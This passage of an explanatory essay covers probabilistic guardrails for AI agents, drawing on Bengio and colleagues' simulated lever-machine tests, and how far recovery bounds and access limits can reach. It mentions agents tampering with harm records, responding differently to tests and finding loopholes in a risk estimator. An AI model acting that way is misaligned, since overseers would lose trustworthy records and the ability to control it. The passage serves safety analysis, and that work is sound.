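Stronger protection also means blocking more actions. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that explodes if a payout is too high. The system began with 1,024 equally likely descriptions of the payouts, so a 95% guarantee would need α below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero. When α was close to one, it blocked few actions, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

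Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, has a 93% chance of causing at least one. A limit on the risk of each action must therefore depend on how many actions the agent will take.

The method can treat any yes-or-no event as harm, so a company could define harm as damage it has not repaired within four hours. The guardrail might then let an agent delete a table that has a tested backup, but stop it from emailing the customer list to a stranger. A single estimate would combine the chance of damage and the chance of late recovery, and it would need data on both. Bengio and colleagues leave the process that supplies data on harm to future work.

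Unnoticed harm would corrupt those data. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are correct. After a recording failure, the data fit the theory about records better, and the system may learn to treat unrecorded harm as no harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the system could count tampering with the records as harmful and try to avoid the first instance. That could help if an agent interferes with the records, but not if the monitor was never able to detect the harm.

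Bengio argues that more computing power would improve the probability estimates, so this kind of safety might grow with AI's capabilities. That would be an advantage over tests that become outdated as models improve. But more computing power can't supply a missing theory, and Bengio and colleagues haven't yet found an efficient way to search for cautious theories or to correct for errors in a learned estimator. An agent might also find loopholes in the estimator.

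### What is left of a recovery bound

Some of these failures worsen a recovery bound but leave it meaningful. Others require evidence that ordinary drills can't provide, and a few make recovery impossible.

| Problem | Effect on the bound | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors, queues and repair tools | Weakens it by lowering p | Test many failures at once and repair without AI |
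| Losses that fall on outsiders | Weakens it by shortening the acceptable t | Accept a deadline set by regulators or those affected |
| Changing failures | Needs other evidence | Retest after changes and add scenarios |
| An agent that responds to tests | Needs other evidence | Stage the damage without the agent and cut off its access |
| Unnoticed harm | Needs other evidence | Plant errors and compare with outside records |
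| Deaths, published weights and lasting disclosures | Leaves only prevention | Keep the agent from taking the action |

A failure can move down this table. Shared errors usually only lower p, but an event that destroys the records, the backups and the means of repair together leaves nothing to recover with. The flood at Fukushima came close to this when it disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency power at once. A company that can't rule out such an event also has to work on preventing it.

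Prevention needs a separate guarantee, and the strongest one available may be a simple limit on what the agent can access. An agent that can't read a patient's file can't disclose what is in it. To check that the agent can't read the file, engineers need an accurate model of the company's permissions, which is much easier to build than a model of everything the agent might do with the file and everyone it might affect.
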